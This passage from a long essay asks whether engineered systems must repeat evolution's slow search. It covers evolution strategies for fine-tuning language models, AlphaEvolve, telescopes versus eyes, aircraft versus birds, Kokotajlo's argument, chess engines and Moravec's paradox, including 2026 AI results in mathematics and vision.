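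The article presents no new data, and its predictions will be hard to test because bacteria, yeast and animals differ in so many other ways. The argument also relies on a result about gradient-based learning, so it depends partly on how closely selection resembles gradient descent. *How Evolution Learns to Generalise*, a more cautious forerunner from 2015, argues that selection favours general patterns of development under the same sorts of conditions that reduce memorising in machine learning. If this is right, inherited solutions can be useful in circumstances that no ancestor faced, which gives some support to the inheritance claim but does not make the search any faster.

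### Evolution strategies

Engineers have also trained neural networks by mutation and selection, using methods called evolution strategies. The original version, from 1965, compared one parent with one offspring and kept the better. In the modern version, the computer makes N copies of a network, adds different random noise to the weights of each and scores them all. It then moves the original network by a weighted average of the noise patterns:

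new weights = old weights + (α/N) × Σ Zᵢεᵢ

Here εᵢ is the noise in copy i, Zᵢ is how many standard deviations that copy scored above or below the average, and α sets the step size. The update adds the noise from copies that scored above average and subtracts the noise from those that scored below it, and it needs no backward pass.

Where backpropagation is available, evolution strategies are an inefficient substitute for it. In 2017 Xingwen Zhang, Jeff Clune and Kenneth Stanley trained an image classifier with about three million weights using both methods. According to *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026), such evolution strategies could match backpropagation step for step, but with populations of thousands to hundreds of thousands. Each step then takes thousands of trials instead of about three.

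Evolution strategies compete better with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things out and training makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. Nobody can run a backward pass through a video game or a verdict of "correct" at the end of a long answer, so reinforcement learning also has to estimate its gradient from random trials and loses much of its advantage. In 2017, Tim Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI tested evolution strategies on Atari games and simulated robots. The results were comparable to those of reinforcement learning, although evolution strategies needed three to ten times as much data on the Atari games. But the networks had at most a few million weights, and the populations numbered about 10,000.

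Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, applied the method to language models with up to eight billion weights, using only 30 copies. The task was Countdown, in which the model has to reach a target by arithmetic. Given 100, 50, 6 and 3, for example, it can reach 950 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. They compared the evolution strategy with two standard reinforcement learning methods, PPO and GRPO, and gave every method the same number of training evaluations. The evolution strategy used one group of settings throughout, while the other methods had their main settings tuned for each model. These are the percentages of problems solved by four of the seven models:

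| Model | Before | PPO | GRPO, groups of 30 | Evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 31.2 | 55.1 | 52.8 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.4 | 11.2 | 13.0 | 16.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

The evolution strategy's average gain across all seven models was 36.4 percentage points, compared with 17.9 for PPO and 21.4 for GRPO with groups of 30. In most cases it matched the reinforcement learning methods' performance with less than a fifth of the evaluations.

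The result is striking, but the test was narrow. A follow-up paper, *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026), objects that Qiu and colleagues used a single dataset for most of their study and did not thoroughly examine what happens to a model as training continues. It concludes that models trained with evolutionary strategies lose abilities they had before.

### Why thirty copies can be enough

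Thirty random directions look hopeless in a space of seven billion dimensions, and as *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) recounts, researchers had long assumed that populations had to number in the thousands. Dailey and colleagues explain the success by splitting each update into a useful part along the slope and a sideways part. In the simplest case, the average sizes are

useful part = α

sideways part = α × √((n − 1)/N)

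A larger population reduces the sideways part of each step and leaves the useful part unchanged. With seven billion weights and 30 copies, the network moves about 15,000 units sideways for every useful one. The 1/n argument is therefore right about the waste, but the waste does little damage because a large language model can change a great deal in most directions without performing worse. The same sideways movement would be ruinous if performance were sensitive to changes in most directions.

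When Dailey and colleagues varied the population size for a seven-billion-weight model learning to solve small Sudoku puzzles, the gain per step rose as the population grew to about 30 copies, then levelled off. For most of the training, all 30 copies solved fewer puzzles than their parent, yet the parent kept improving.

Random noise patterns with billions of entries all have almost exactly the same length, so the noise does roughly the same general damage to every copy. Comparing the copies cancels that damage and leaves the differences due to the slope. The averaged update is much shorter than the noise in any one copy, about an eleventh as long with this experiment's settings. Because the general damage grows with the square of the length, the update does less than a hundredth as much of it as the noise in one copy, while the useful part can remain about half as large as in a typical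 copy.

When Dailey and colleagues moved the model towards the best of the 30 copies, by a step as long as the usual update, it improved more slowly than when they used all 30 scores. The other 29 scores also contain information about the slope, which simple survival of the fittest discards.

The right population size also depends on the scoring. In *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cho and Han (2026) stopped rescaling the scores in each round and could then improve models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights using just two copies. They attribute many failures of small populations to the way researchers design and rescale rewards. For instance, if every answer is scored as either right or wrong, two copies often tie, and the comparison provides no information.

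*Hyper-ES* (2026) argues, however, that sideways movement makes training unstable, and proposes searching only a small set of directions already known to be relevant to the task. Sideways movement could also help explain the forgetting, because the scores measure only the current task, so training would not correct a sideways change that damages another skill.

All these language-model experiments started with models pretrained by gradient descent. The evolution strategy only adjusted a model that could already produce language and do some arithmetic, so its success with 30 copies is weak evidence that a similar search could have produced the model from scratch.

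### AlphaEvolve: selection with informed mutation

Gradient descent needs numbers that it can change smoothly. A computer program offers nothing of the kind, since changing one character usually breaks it, but selection can work on anything that has a score. Researchers have evolved programs for decades, with handwritten rules for mutating and combining them. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in May 2025, hands that job to language models. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a loop that runs as follows:

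1. A person writes a starting program, marks the parts that may change and supplies an evaluator, which is code that runs any candidate program and scores it.
2. The system picks a parent program from a database, along with some earlier programs to serve as inspiration.
3. It puts these programs and their scores into a prompt, often with background on the problem.
4. A language model proposes edits, and the system applies them to the parent to make a child.
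5. The evaluator tests the child, usually starting with easy tests so that bad programs drop out early.
6. The child and its scores go into the database, which preserves a variety of good programs as well as the best one, and the loop returns to step 2.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 grids of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. Since 1969, the best method that also extends to larger grids had needed 49. AlphaEvolve found the new method by improving a program that searches for such methods, over 15 mutations. The starting program used gradient descent, so an evolutionary outer loop was redesigning a gradient-based inner loop. On a set of more than 50 mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer in about 75 per cent of cases and beat it in about 20 per cent.

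*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes a system in which an evaluator acts as the fitness function and a language model supplies the variation. Selection works almost as it does in natural evolution, but the variation isn't blind. The model was trained on a great deal of code and mathematics, and its prompt includes earlier attempts and their results. It can also plan ahead by making two changes at once that would be useless separately.

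Inheritance also differs. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026), on a related problem about very large grids, reports better results when each child program started from the best solution its parent had found. A mouse, by contrast, cannot pass what it has learned about the local cats to its offspring through its DNA.

There is some evidence that AlphaEvolve's results depend on both the quality of its language model's proposals and the accumulation of successful ones. FunSearch, an earlier DeepMind system with smaller language models, used millions of samples, while AlphaEvolve needs only thousands. However, AlphaEvolve also uses richer prompts and slower, more thorough tests, so the language models may not account for the whole difference. Novikov and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve with parts switched off one at a time. Results got worse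 when they used only a small language model, and also when they gave the model the same starting program every time instead of letting it build on earlier successes.

Informed mutation can be wasteful too. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) analysed 121 runs, each of 100 rounds, from four similar systems. About 30 per cent of the lines of code that the models added were exact copies of lines deleted earlier in the same lineage. On the mathematical tasks, the winning program was typically only six generations from the start, so most of the effort went into branches that did not lead to it. Pelleriti and colleagues also took programs from the middle of runs and tuned their numerical settings with 24 trials each. In 13 of 15 comparisons, the tuned program equalled or beat the final result of the whole run, so much of the later evolution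 on those tasks amounted to adjusting a few numbers.

Together, these experiments suggest that blind variation is the weak part of evolution. Engineers get much better results by replacing it with a calculated gradient or an informed guess, but they keep returning to the other part, testing candidates and building on those that do well. Natural selection does this poorly because luck can eliminate a good variant, whereas AlphaEvolve can store a good program indefinitely. But natural selection has the great advantage that nobody has to design its test. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts who used AlphaEvolve spent many months working out which constraints and scores would lead it to valid solutions.

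This weakens the search claim, since evolution was slow largely because of blind mutation and crude feedback, and engineers can avoid both. It does not show how fast a search for intelligence could go without help from existing intelligence, because AlphaEvolve's proposals come from models trained on human writing, and people wrote the tests that score them.

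## Telescopes and aircraft: machines that outdo evolved organs

Image-forming eyes are more than 500 million years old. Dutch spectacle makers built the first telescopes in about 1608, and by January 1610 Galileo had used one to find moons around Jupiter. People who reject the head-start objection like this example because a few years of grinding lenses seem to have beaten half a billion years of selection.

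### How a telescope beats an eye

Light spreads out slightly when it passes through an opening, an effect called diffraction. Even a perfect lens therefore turns a distant star into a small disc, and two stars look like one if their discs overlap too much. The smallest angle at which a perfect lens can separate them is about

θ = 1.22 × λ / D

where λ is the wavelength of the light, D is the diameter of the opening and the answer is in radians. Take green light, with a wavelength of 0.00055 millimetres, and a daylight pupil 3 millimetres wide. The formula gives 0.00022 radians, or about 46 arcseconds, where an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree.

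People with good sight can separate details about 60 arcseconds apart, equivalent to a millimetre seen from 3.4 metres away. No instrument with an opening the size of the eye's 3-millimetre pupil could do much better. The light-sensitive cells at the centre of the retina are about 30 arcseconds apart, close enough to record most of the detail that the pupil lets through. In dim light the pupil widens to about 7 millimetres, which would allow a resolution of 20 arcseconds if the lens were perfect, but flaws towards the edge of a real lens blur the image.

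The main mirror of the Hubble Space Telescope is 2.4 metres across, 800 times as wide as a 3-millimetre pupil. By the same formula, it can separate details about 0.06 arcseconds apart, equivalent to a millimetre seen from 3.6 kilometres away. The mirror has about 120,000 times the area of a fully open pupil, and the telescope's cameras can add up light for an hour, compared with about a third of a second for the eye.

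The Hubble Space Telescope produces sharper images than an eye because its aperture is 2.4 metres wide rather than 3 millimetres, and because it orbits above the atmosphere, where moving air cannot blur the image. Engineers did not find a better way to focus light through a pupil-sized hole, and no animal could carry a 2.4-metre eye. The age of the eye therefore indicates how long selection has been refining eyes small enough to fit in a head, but it is a poor guide to how hard it is to get a sharper image when size doesn't matter.

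It is also easy to exaggerate how quickly telescopes outdid the eye. Galileo's telescope only aided the eye, since his retina and brain still did the seeing. In the 1880s, astronomers' photographs first showed stars that were too faint for anyone to see through the same telescope.

### Seeing a single photon

Light arrives in packets called photons, and a rod, the kind of retinal cell that works in dim light, can respond to just one, which is the least any detector can respond to. Whether a person can notice one photon is harder to establish. Experiments in the 1940s suggested that people need about five to seven.

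In *Direct detection of a single photon by humans*, Tinsley, Molodtsov and colleagues (2016) used a light source that makes photons in pairs. A camera detected one of the pair, confirming that the other was on its way to the volunteer's eye. Three young men sat in the dark and said which of two short intervals had contained the photon. In 2,420 confirmed trials they were right 51.6 per cent of the time, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. When they felt most confident, they were right 60 per cent of the time.

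Only about 6 per cent of these photons produced a signal in the eye, so even someone who noticed every signal and guessed the rest of the time would have scored only 53 per cent. The finding is still disputed. *Processing of single-photon responses in the mammalian On and Off retinal pathways* cites another experiment in which people detected hardly any single photons, and describes a retinal pathway that discards almost all single-photon signals before they reach the brain.

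*Retinal and post-retinal contributions to the quantum efficiency of the human eye* ranks the eye alongside the best man-made detectors. That comparison is fair for the smallest signal a rod cell can register, but not for the share of light the eye catches. Most photons that enter the eye never trigger a rod, while a good astronomical camera registers about nine in ten of the photons that reach its sensor.

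### Birds and aircraft

Aircraft fly much faster than birds and carry much more. A Boeing 747-400 cruises at about 900 kilometres an hour with some 400 passengers, while no bird could lift one passenger. The difference in energy efficiency is smaller. AI Impacts' *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* (2020) compares flyers by how many kilograms they can move one metre with one joule of energy.

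*Energy efficiency of Boeing 747-400* (Fernandez, 2020) reports that the jet burns 10.77 kilograms of fuel per kilometre, which contain 474 megajoules. The plane weighs 183.5 tonnes empty and up to 396.9 tonnes at take-off, so each joule moves between 0.39 and 0.83 kilograms one metre. *Energy efficiency of wandering albatross flight* (Fernandez, 2020) uses an average speed of 12 metres a second and a power of about 50 watts to get 1.4 to 3.0 kilograms for the bird. On these figures, the albatross is roughly two to eight times as efficient as the jet.

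However, the estimate leaves out the wind, which gives albatrosses much of their energy. The bar-tailed godwit is a fairer comparison because it flaps all the way. In *Extreme Endurance Migration*, Hedenström (2010) reports that it flies 11,000 kilometres from Alaska to New Zealand in about eight days, burning 0.42 per cent of its body mass per hour. If all of that is fat, at 39 megajoules per kilogram, the godwit moves about 0.36 kilograms one metre per joule. Hedenström's own figure for the energy it uses in flight implies about 0.26.

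| Flyer | Typical speed, km/h | Kilograms moved one metre per joule |
|---|---|---|
| Wandering albatross | 43 | 1.4–3.0, not counting wind |
| Bar-tailed godwit | 58 | 0.26–0.36 |
| Wright Flyer, 1903 | 48 | 0.02–0.06 |
| Boeing 747-400 | 900 | 0.39–0.83 |

A jumbo jet uses no more energy than the godwit to move each kilogram of its own weight a given distance, and it flies about 15 times as fast. If we count only passengers and luggage, at 100 kilograms per passenger, the jet's figure drops to about 0.08 kilogram-kilometres per kilojoule, but the godwit has no payload to compare. If we ignore mass and compare only distance per kilojoule, the result reverses. A monarch butterfly travels at least 100 kilometres on a kilojoule and a 747 about two millimetres, mainly because the butterfly weighs half a gram.

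Drones can now stay in the air longer than godwits. In 2010, Hedenström wrote that the godwit far outstripped every aircraft, as the record for a continuous flight was then 82 hours, set by a solar-powered drone called Zephyr. In 2022, a later Zephyr flew for about 1,500 hours and covered more than 55,000 kilometres. That same year, a five-month-old godwit flew 13,560 kilometres from Alaska to Tasmania in 11 days (BirdLife Australia, 2022). The drone collects energy as it flies, while the bird has to carry all of its fuel from the start.

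AI Impacts later added the Zephyr drone to its comparison and concluded that it was 50 times as efficient as the best animal. That figure is wrong because AI Impacts' *Energy efficiency of Airbus Zephyr S* (2022) divides the distance of the whole flight by the energy in one battery charge, although the drone's solar panels recharged the battery every day.

### Leaves and solar panels

Plants are a much easier target than eyes or godwits. Crops typically store about 1 per cent or less of the sunlight that reaches them over a year. pv magazine's *All solar cell efficiencies at a glance* (2026) lists records of 34.3 per cent for a solar cell of 261 square centimetres and 29.4 per cent for a panel of 1.7 square metres. Both put a layer of perovskite, a crystal that absorbs the bluer part of sunlight, on top of silicon, which absorbs the redder part. Silicon alone has reached 27.9 per cent and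 is nearing its practical limits, according to ACAP's *What do Professor Martin Green’s latest Solar Cell Efficiency Tables #67 tell us?*

These percentages are not directly comparable, because a panel makes electricity and a plant makes sugar, which stores energy. *Comparing Photosynthetic and Photovoltaic Efficiencies and Recognizing the Potential for Improvement* (Blankenship, Tiede and Barber, 2011) therefore assumes that the electricity is used to split water to make hydrogen, which also stores energy. Solar cells were still more efficient over a year, although plants can exceed their yearly average for short periods in good conditions. If splitting water keeps 70 per cent of the electrical energy, a record panel in test conditions would store about a fifth of the sunlight's energy as hydrogen.

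Photosynthesis is old, but selection has not brought it close to the efficiency physics allows. Plants capture light with two linked systems that compete for light because they absorb mostly the same colours. According to The Kurzweil Library's *Solar cells more efficient than photosynthesis*, Blankenship and colleagues suggested replacing one system with a bacterial version, which they estimated would double the efficiency. Like the giraffe's nerve, the arrangement may have lasted because it works well enough.

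### Kokotajlo's argument from birds and planes

These comparisons concern organs that engineers understand well, unlike the brain. In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, argues that the brain's complexity and efficiency are hardly reasons to expect slow progress in AI, though people often cite them as such. He argues that evolution would have produced a complicated, efficient and puzzling brain even if a simple design, ten times as large, could do the same work.

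He gives several reasons. Energy needs and childbirth limit the size of the brain, so selection favours clever ways to save space. Learning everything from experience would require a much longer childhood, in which the child might die, so selection builds in instincts. Over many generations of animals, useful complications have a huge number of chances to arise. A very capable animal with no built-in drives would not necessarily try to reproduce. Much of the brain's complexity may therefore exist to give it the right goals.

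Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change beliefs, makes the argument precise. To update the odds that human-level AI is hard to build, we multiply them by

P(complex brain if AI is hard) / P(complex brain if AI is easy)

where P stands for probability. If the two probabilities are 0.99 and 0.9, the odds rise by only a tenth. Kokotajlo's argument is that the two are nearly equal. He doesn't need to show that AI is easy, and critics can't answer him by listing more intricate features of the brain, since such features are likely in either case.

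An example in *Why can animals outrun robots?* (Burden, 2024) supports him. One parasitic wasp destroys more than 7,000 of its roughly 7,400 nerve cells before adulthood, then flies, finds hosts and infects them with fewer than 400. Burden, a roboticist, doubts that he could balance an upside-down pendulum with so few. Selection can evidently produce nervous systems so small that engineers struggle to explain how they work, but engineers can build a flying machine without making its controls that small.

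The premise that evolution makes things efficient by default is weaker. In *Theoretical morphospace reveals mixed optimisation of the avian wing planform* (2026), Walters, Liu and colleagues generated a range of possible wing outlines, scored them on four measures related to flight and placed 1,139 real bird wings among them. Birds that hover or dive, such as hummingbirds and penguins, had nearly ideal wing shapes. The wings of albatrosses and their relatives were on average only about 65 per cent similar to the best shape for energy-efficient long-distance flight, and many songbirds' wings were not close to the best shape for any measure or combination tested. Walters says in the University of Bristol's *Most birds have not evolved optimal wing-shapes for flight, study finds* that a good enough shape is sufficient for most birds.

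An outline is only part of a wing, and a shape that scores badly may help with something the researchers did not measure, such as courtship displays. But insects show a similar pattern. *Morphological constraints in hymenopteran forewings limit flight efficiency optimization* (Fadel, Milla Carmona and colleagues, 2025) reports that 298 forewings of sawflies, wasps, bees and ants cluster among shapes with only moderate flight performance. Together with photosynthesis, these results suggest that selection makes some organs highly efficient and leaves others mediocre. This does little to weaken Kokotajlo's conclusion, because if some of the brain is also merely good enough, engineers have more room to do better.

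His claim that evolution produces clever improvements with almost no effort also needs qualifying, because selection is slow in large animals. But animals have had hundreds of millions of years to accumulate complications, which is long enough for his argument to hold.

### How much the invention of flight proves

Kokotajlo also uses the aeroplane as a historical precedent. In the late nineteenth century, a sceptic could have pointed out that nobody knew how birds soared without flapping or stayed stable, and that evolution had needed countless generations to produce them. Kokotajlo guessed that people would fly soon after engines matched bird muscle in power relative to weight. A research assistant then collected data on historical engines, which supported the guess. By his account, progress in engines determined the decade in which the aeroplane was invented, though insight and experiment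 determined who invented it.

The Wright brothers' engine produced about 12 horsepower and weighed about 80 kilograms. Their aircraft flew even though it needed at least 20 times as much energy as an albatross to move a kilogram one metre. But engine power alone was not enough. Samuel Langley's aircraft had an engine with nearly four times as much power per kilogram, and it crashed into the Potomac nine days before the Wrights flew. The Wrights had also spent years learning to control gliders.

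To show how easy flight becomes with a powerful enough engine, Kokotajlo imagined a craft with rotors above a low centre of gravity. He later conceded that this arrangement would not keep it stable. Small drones now fly with a similarly simple frame, but only because sensors and a computer adjust their rotors many times a second.

The larger weakness is that flight is only one case, and a successful one. Kokotajlo himself calls it weak evidence and asks for a study of other attempts to build what nature already has. Running is a less encouraging case. In *Why animals can outrun robots* (2024), Burden and colleagues compared the power supplies, frames, muscles or motors, sensors and control systems of animals and robots. With few exceptions the engineered parts were as good or better, yet animals ran with more agility, range and robustness. The reviewers attribute this to how well the parts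 work together. A prediction that robots would run like animals once their motors matched muscle would therefore have been wrong.

Flight and running suggest that matching nature on one key quantity can bring success within a few years, but only if that quantity was what held engineers back. Kokotajlo's candidates for AI are a neural network's size and training time, and he tentatively uses the computation in one human lifetime as a milestone. Evidence from birds can't show whether these are the key quantities for AI, which is a separate empirical question.

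He says a good argument for slow progress would name a specific property of the brain, show that powerful AI needs it, and show that engineers are unlikely to find it soon after networks become large enough. Claiming that the brain is wonderfully complicated does none of these. In the case of aircraft, an argument based on soaring without flapping would fail because a plane can do without it. A plane does need control, but the Wrights solved that problem within a few years.

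### A camera cannot heal itself

The machines' advantages so far depend on which measure is chosen. A scratch on the surface of the eye usually heals in a day or two, and tears wash away dust. The eye also grows from a single fertilised cell, along with the rest of the body, and runs on energy from food. A camera can't repair itself, and people have to build, charge and clean it. Those who stress the power of evolution therefore object that comparing sharpness alone ignores everything else selection rewarded. Comparisons between solar panels and plants have the same limitation, because a plant can grow from a seed and must stay alive on the energy it captures.

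The usual reply is that an astronomer wants sharp pictures and does not care whether the telescope can reproduce. People and other machines can supply whatever the telescope lacks. Hubble went into orbit in 1990 with a misshapen mirror that could not heal, so astronauts fitted corrective optics in 1993. In Burden's example, an animal's metabolism would take a runner at least ten times as far on one load of fuel as petrol or batteries could, but the advantage disappears if there are filling stations or sockets along the way.

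This reply works when people can state what they want, measure it separately and provide the rest themselves. It fails when nobody can reach the machine to repair it. A probe at the edge of the solar system, for example, needs some of the robustness that living things have. The reply also fails when what people want depends on many abilities at once. A robot with excellent motors and cameras may still fall over when running on rough ground.

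Sometimes the chosen measure leaves out part of what the user needs. Someone who buys a camera for its resolution may discover on a wet mountain that waterproofing mattered more. An employer who only wants a machine to translate manuals need not care that it cannot feed itself. But the employer may want to replace an employee who also notices odd requests, calms angry customers and copes when the computer system fails. Whether a machine can match a person across that whole job also depends on how well it does these other tasks and combines them with translation.

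## Chess engines, mathematics and eyesight: old and new abilities

A telescope outperforms the eye at a task for which selection refined the eye over hundreds of millions of years. By contrast, people have played chess and its forerunners for only about 1,500 years, or 60 generations, which is far too short for selection to have improved anyone's play. Chess players rely on memory, eyesight and foresight that evolved for other purposes. Evolution therefore gave people no long head start over chess engines, or over pocket calculators in long division.

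Chess engines are evidence against the once-common belief that playing at their level takes something only a human mind has. How strong that evidence is depends on where their skill came from, because engineers could have copied it from people.

### How Deep Blue and AlphaZero reached their strength

In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ games to 2½. It relied on searching ahead. A chess position offers about 35 legal moves on average, so looking six moves ahead, counting each player's moves separately, leads to 35⁶ positions, or about 1.8 billion. A method called alpha-beta search skips most of them. If the program has found a move for White that keeps the game level, and then finds that a second move lets Black win White's queen, it can drop the second move without examining Black's other replies. If it tries the best moves first, it needs to examine only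 about 86,000 of the 1.8 billion positions, and it can use the time saved to look further ahead.

Deep Blue had 480 chess chips and examined about 200 million positions a second. The rules it used to score the positions where its search stopped came from people. Design slides from Hot Chips, a conference on new processors, list the aim of building in every evaluation term from chess books. Such a term might add points for an extra knight or subtract them for an exposed king. The designers added more terms to deal with every known weakness of computer players. Deep Blue therefore did have a head start, but from centuries of human play rather than from evolution.

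AlphaZero, a later program from DeepMind, used no human games and no chess books. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, started with a neural network whose weights were random. Given a position, the network produces a probability for each move and a forecast of the result, v, between −1 for a loss and +1 for a win. Before each move in training, AlphaZero explored 800 continuations, concentrating on moves that the network rated highly. The share of the exploration that each move received is usually a better guide to good moves than the network's first impression. When the game ended with result z, gradient descent adjusted the weights to reduce

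error = (z − v)² − Σ πᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the network's probability for move i and πᵢ is that move's share of the exploration. (The full formula also has a small penalty for large weights.) The first term improves the forecast. The second makes the network's first impressions more like the results of its own search, so the next search starts from better guesses.

AlphaZero played 44 million games against itself in nine hours, using 5,000 specialised chips to generate the games and 64 to train the network. A person playing ten games a day for 60 years would need 200 lifetimes to match that. After four hours it was stronger than Stockfish, a leading conventional engine, and in a 100-game match it won 28 and drew the rest. Critics objected that Stockfish had too little memory for a fair match, but Scientific American reports that AlphaZero won 155 games and lost six in a later 1,000-game match.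 AlphaZero examined only 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, because its network was much better at picking out promising moves.

AlphaZero still depended on human input. Silver and colleagues designed its learning method and gave it the exact rules, a network whose layout matched the grid of the board, the typical number of legal moves and a maximum length for games. The same method and settings worked for Go and for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, but each game needed its own network. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on games and reinforcement learning, notes that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well.

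In chess, a few hours of self-play replaced centuries of human knowledge. This was possible because the rules fully define the game and a computer can play more than a thousand games a second. A robot learning to climb real stairs cannot practise that fast.

### Moravec's paradox

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Hans Moravec observed that computers could fairly easily match adults at draughts or intelligence tests, but not one-year-olds at perception and movement. This became known as Moravec's paradox. Moravec explained it by evolution, in a passage that *A critique of pure learning* (Zador, 2019) quotes at length. He wrote that the sensory and motor parts of the brain encode "a billion years of experience about the nature of the world", while abstract thought may be less than 100,000 years old. He thought abstract thought seemed hard only because people had not yet mastered it.

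If selection has acted on seeing and moving for much longer than on reasoning, the brain should have far more elaborate machinery for them. People underestimate how much this machinery does because it runs without conscious effort. Engineers have to build a substitute from scratch. If abilities that evolved for longer take more work to replicate, machines should match people first at recent abilities, such as algebra, and last at old ones, such as seeing and running.

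The final step in Moravec's argument is the weakest. Engineers do not always need a long time to match what selection took a long time to refine, and telescopes are one example. The argument works only if the step holds for abilities that depend on a great deal of brain processing, even if it fails for lenses and wings.

The early history of computing fits well. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, notes that computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s but only matched people at drawing a box around each cat in a photograph in the 2010s. Current evidence is more mixed.

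### Recent abilities: mathematics in 2026

People have been proving theorems for about 2,500 years, which makes mathematics one of the most recent human abilities. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with Claude, the company's AI model. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns where a particular function equals zero, which determines how regularly prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers.

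The proof consists of 17 million lines in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proved the right statement, and several checking programs written by different people had accepted the proof. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that all 175,187 modules compiled without an error.

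The result seems to have required Alpöge's expertise, unlike other recent results from AI, according to *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly column on mathematics and AI. He wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". The short explanation he posted made no sense to experts in the field, one of whom told the magazine that the Lean version was the only reason to take it seriously. Claude had therefore matched people at finding a correct proof, but not yet at explaining one.

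The Riemann hypothesis was one of many such results that year. In May an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, a famous claim in geometry. Quanta Magazine reports that the company released ten more results on 1 August and hundreds of papers on 6 October, none of which listed a human author. By September, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), a complete Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem from Anthropic "hardly caused a stir". QbitAI, a Chinese technology outlet, reported that month that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent on the revised Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems that experts had written to be difficult. The best score in July 2025 had been about 5 per cent.

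### Old abilities: eyesight and movement

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, gave 18 AI models 544 questions that most people can answer in about a minute. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Misperceiving a picture accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers. The most common faults were misjudging a position, direction or path, and miscounting objects.

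The 73 per cent partly reflects the mix of questions, 58 per cent of which came with a picture. Even so, the models must have made about twice as many errors per picture question as per text question, or more. Extra reasoning also helped much less with pictures. When Kelly and colleagues reduced the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, its score for consistently right answers fell by 42 percentage points on mathematical and symbolic questions but by only 3 on visual ones. Moravec would expect this if seeing depends on machinery that deliberate thought cannot replace, but it could also mean that the models lose detail when they first convert a picture into numbers.

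But the best models are at most slightly behind people on these questions. The top five got 96 to 98 per cent right on a single try. People working alone with pen and paper got 91 per cent right on the 136 questions from which the researchers developed the rest. The models did worse when they had to answer four versions of a question correctly four times each. The top five did this for 86 per cent of the sets of four on average, and the best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, did it for 92 per cent. Nobody gave the human volunteers this test. If their errors were independent, people with a 9 per cent error rate would get all sixteen answers right only about a fifth of the time.

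The exam also allows an unusually direct comparison of which questions are hard for people and which are hard for models. Before Kelly and colleagues removed the questions that people often got wrong, people were most accurate on visual questions, at 84 per cent, and least accurate on mathematical and algorithmic ones, at 76 per cent. Models were least accurate on visual questions, at 83 per cent, and most accurate on mathematical and algorithmic ones, at 98 per cent. However, the researchers had kept only questions that at least one model in a small panel had got wrong. They probably had to write fiddly arithmetic and logic questions to make a model fail, and fiddly questions are harder for people too.

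Models did much worse on another vision test. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,876 visual questions, each of which three people had answered correctly. GPT-6 Astra did best of eight models, but it solved only 65.6 per cent of the questions with three tries at each. It also had the best result on counting, at 27.5 per cent. The same model had scored 96.8 per cent on a single try in *Humanity's First Exam*. Much of the difference must come from the choice of questions, since Su and colleagues removed those that models had already mastered. Neither score measures what share of everyday seeing a machine can do.

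Some visual errors seem harder to reduce than others. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), models that could work through 387 tasks in several steps misidentified a person, object or role 147 times, down from 181. But the number of times they mistook an overlap in a flat picture for an alignment in depth barely changed, from 102 to 101.

On Moravec's account, movement should be the hardest ability for machines to match. In their 2024 review, Burden and colleagues found that animals still outran robots, which supports him, but robotics has been changing quickly, so the review is weak evidence about robots today. Driving is evidence against his account. It is a recent skill, but it depends on the old abilities to see and judge motion, and Narayanan (2026) reports in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that self-driving cars are already much safer than human drivers.

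### Does the order match?

Machines became good at arithmetic, chess and mathematical proof while remaining poor at running and some kinds of seeing, as Moravec's explanation predicts. Two cases do not fit this order. Machines became good at naming the objects in photographs soon after 2012, about a decade before they could hold an ordinary conversation, even though animals recognised objects hundreds of millions of years before anyone spoke. Research mathematics is more recent than either ability, but machines learned it last of the three.

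A defender of Moravec can explain the second case by arguing that only the best people can do research mathematics, after decades of training, whereas every child can name objects. A fairer comparison would then use ordinary arithmetic, which machines mastered in the 1950s. This argument does not explain the case of conversation, since children can converse too.

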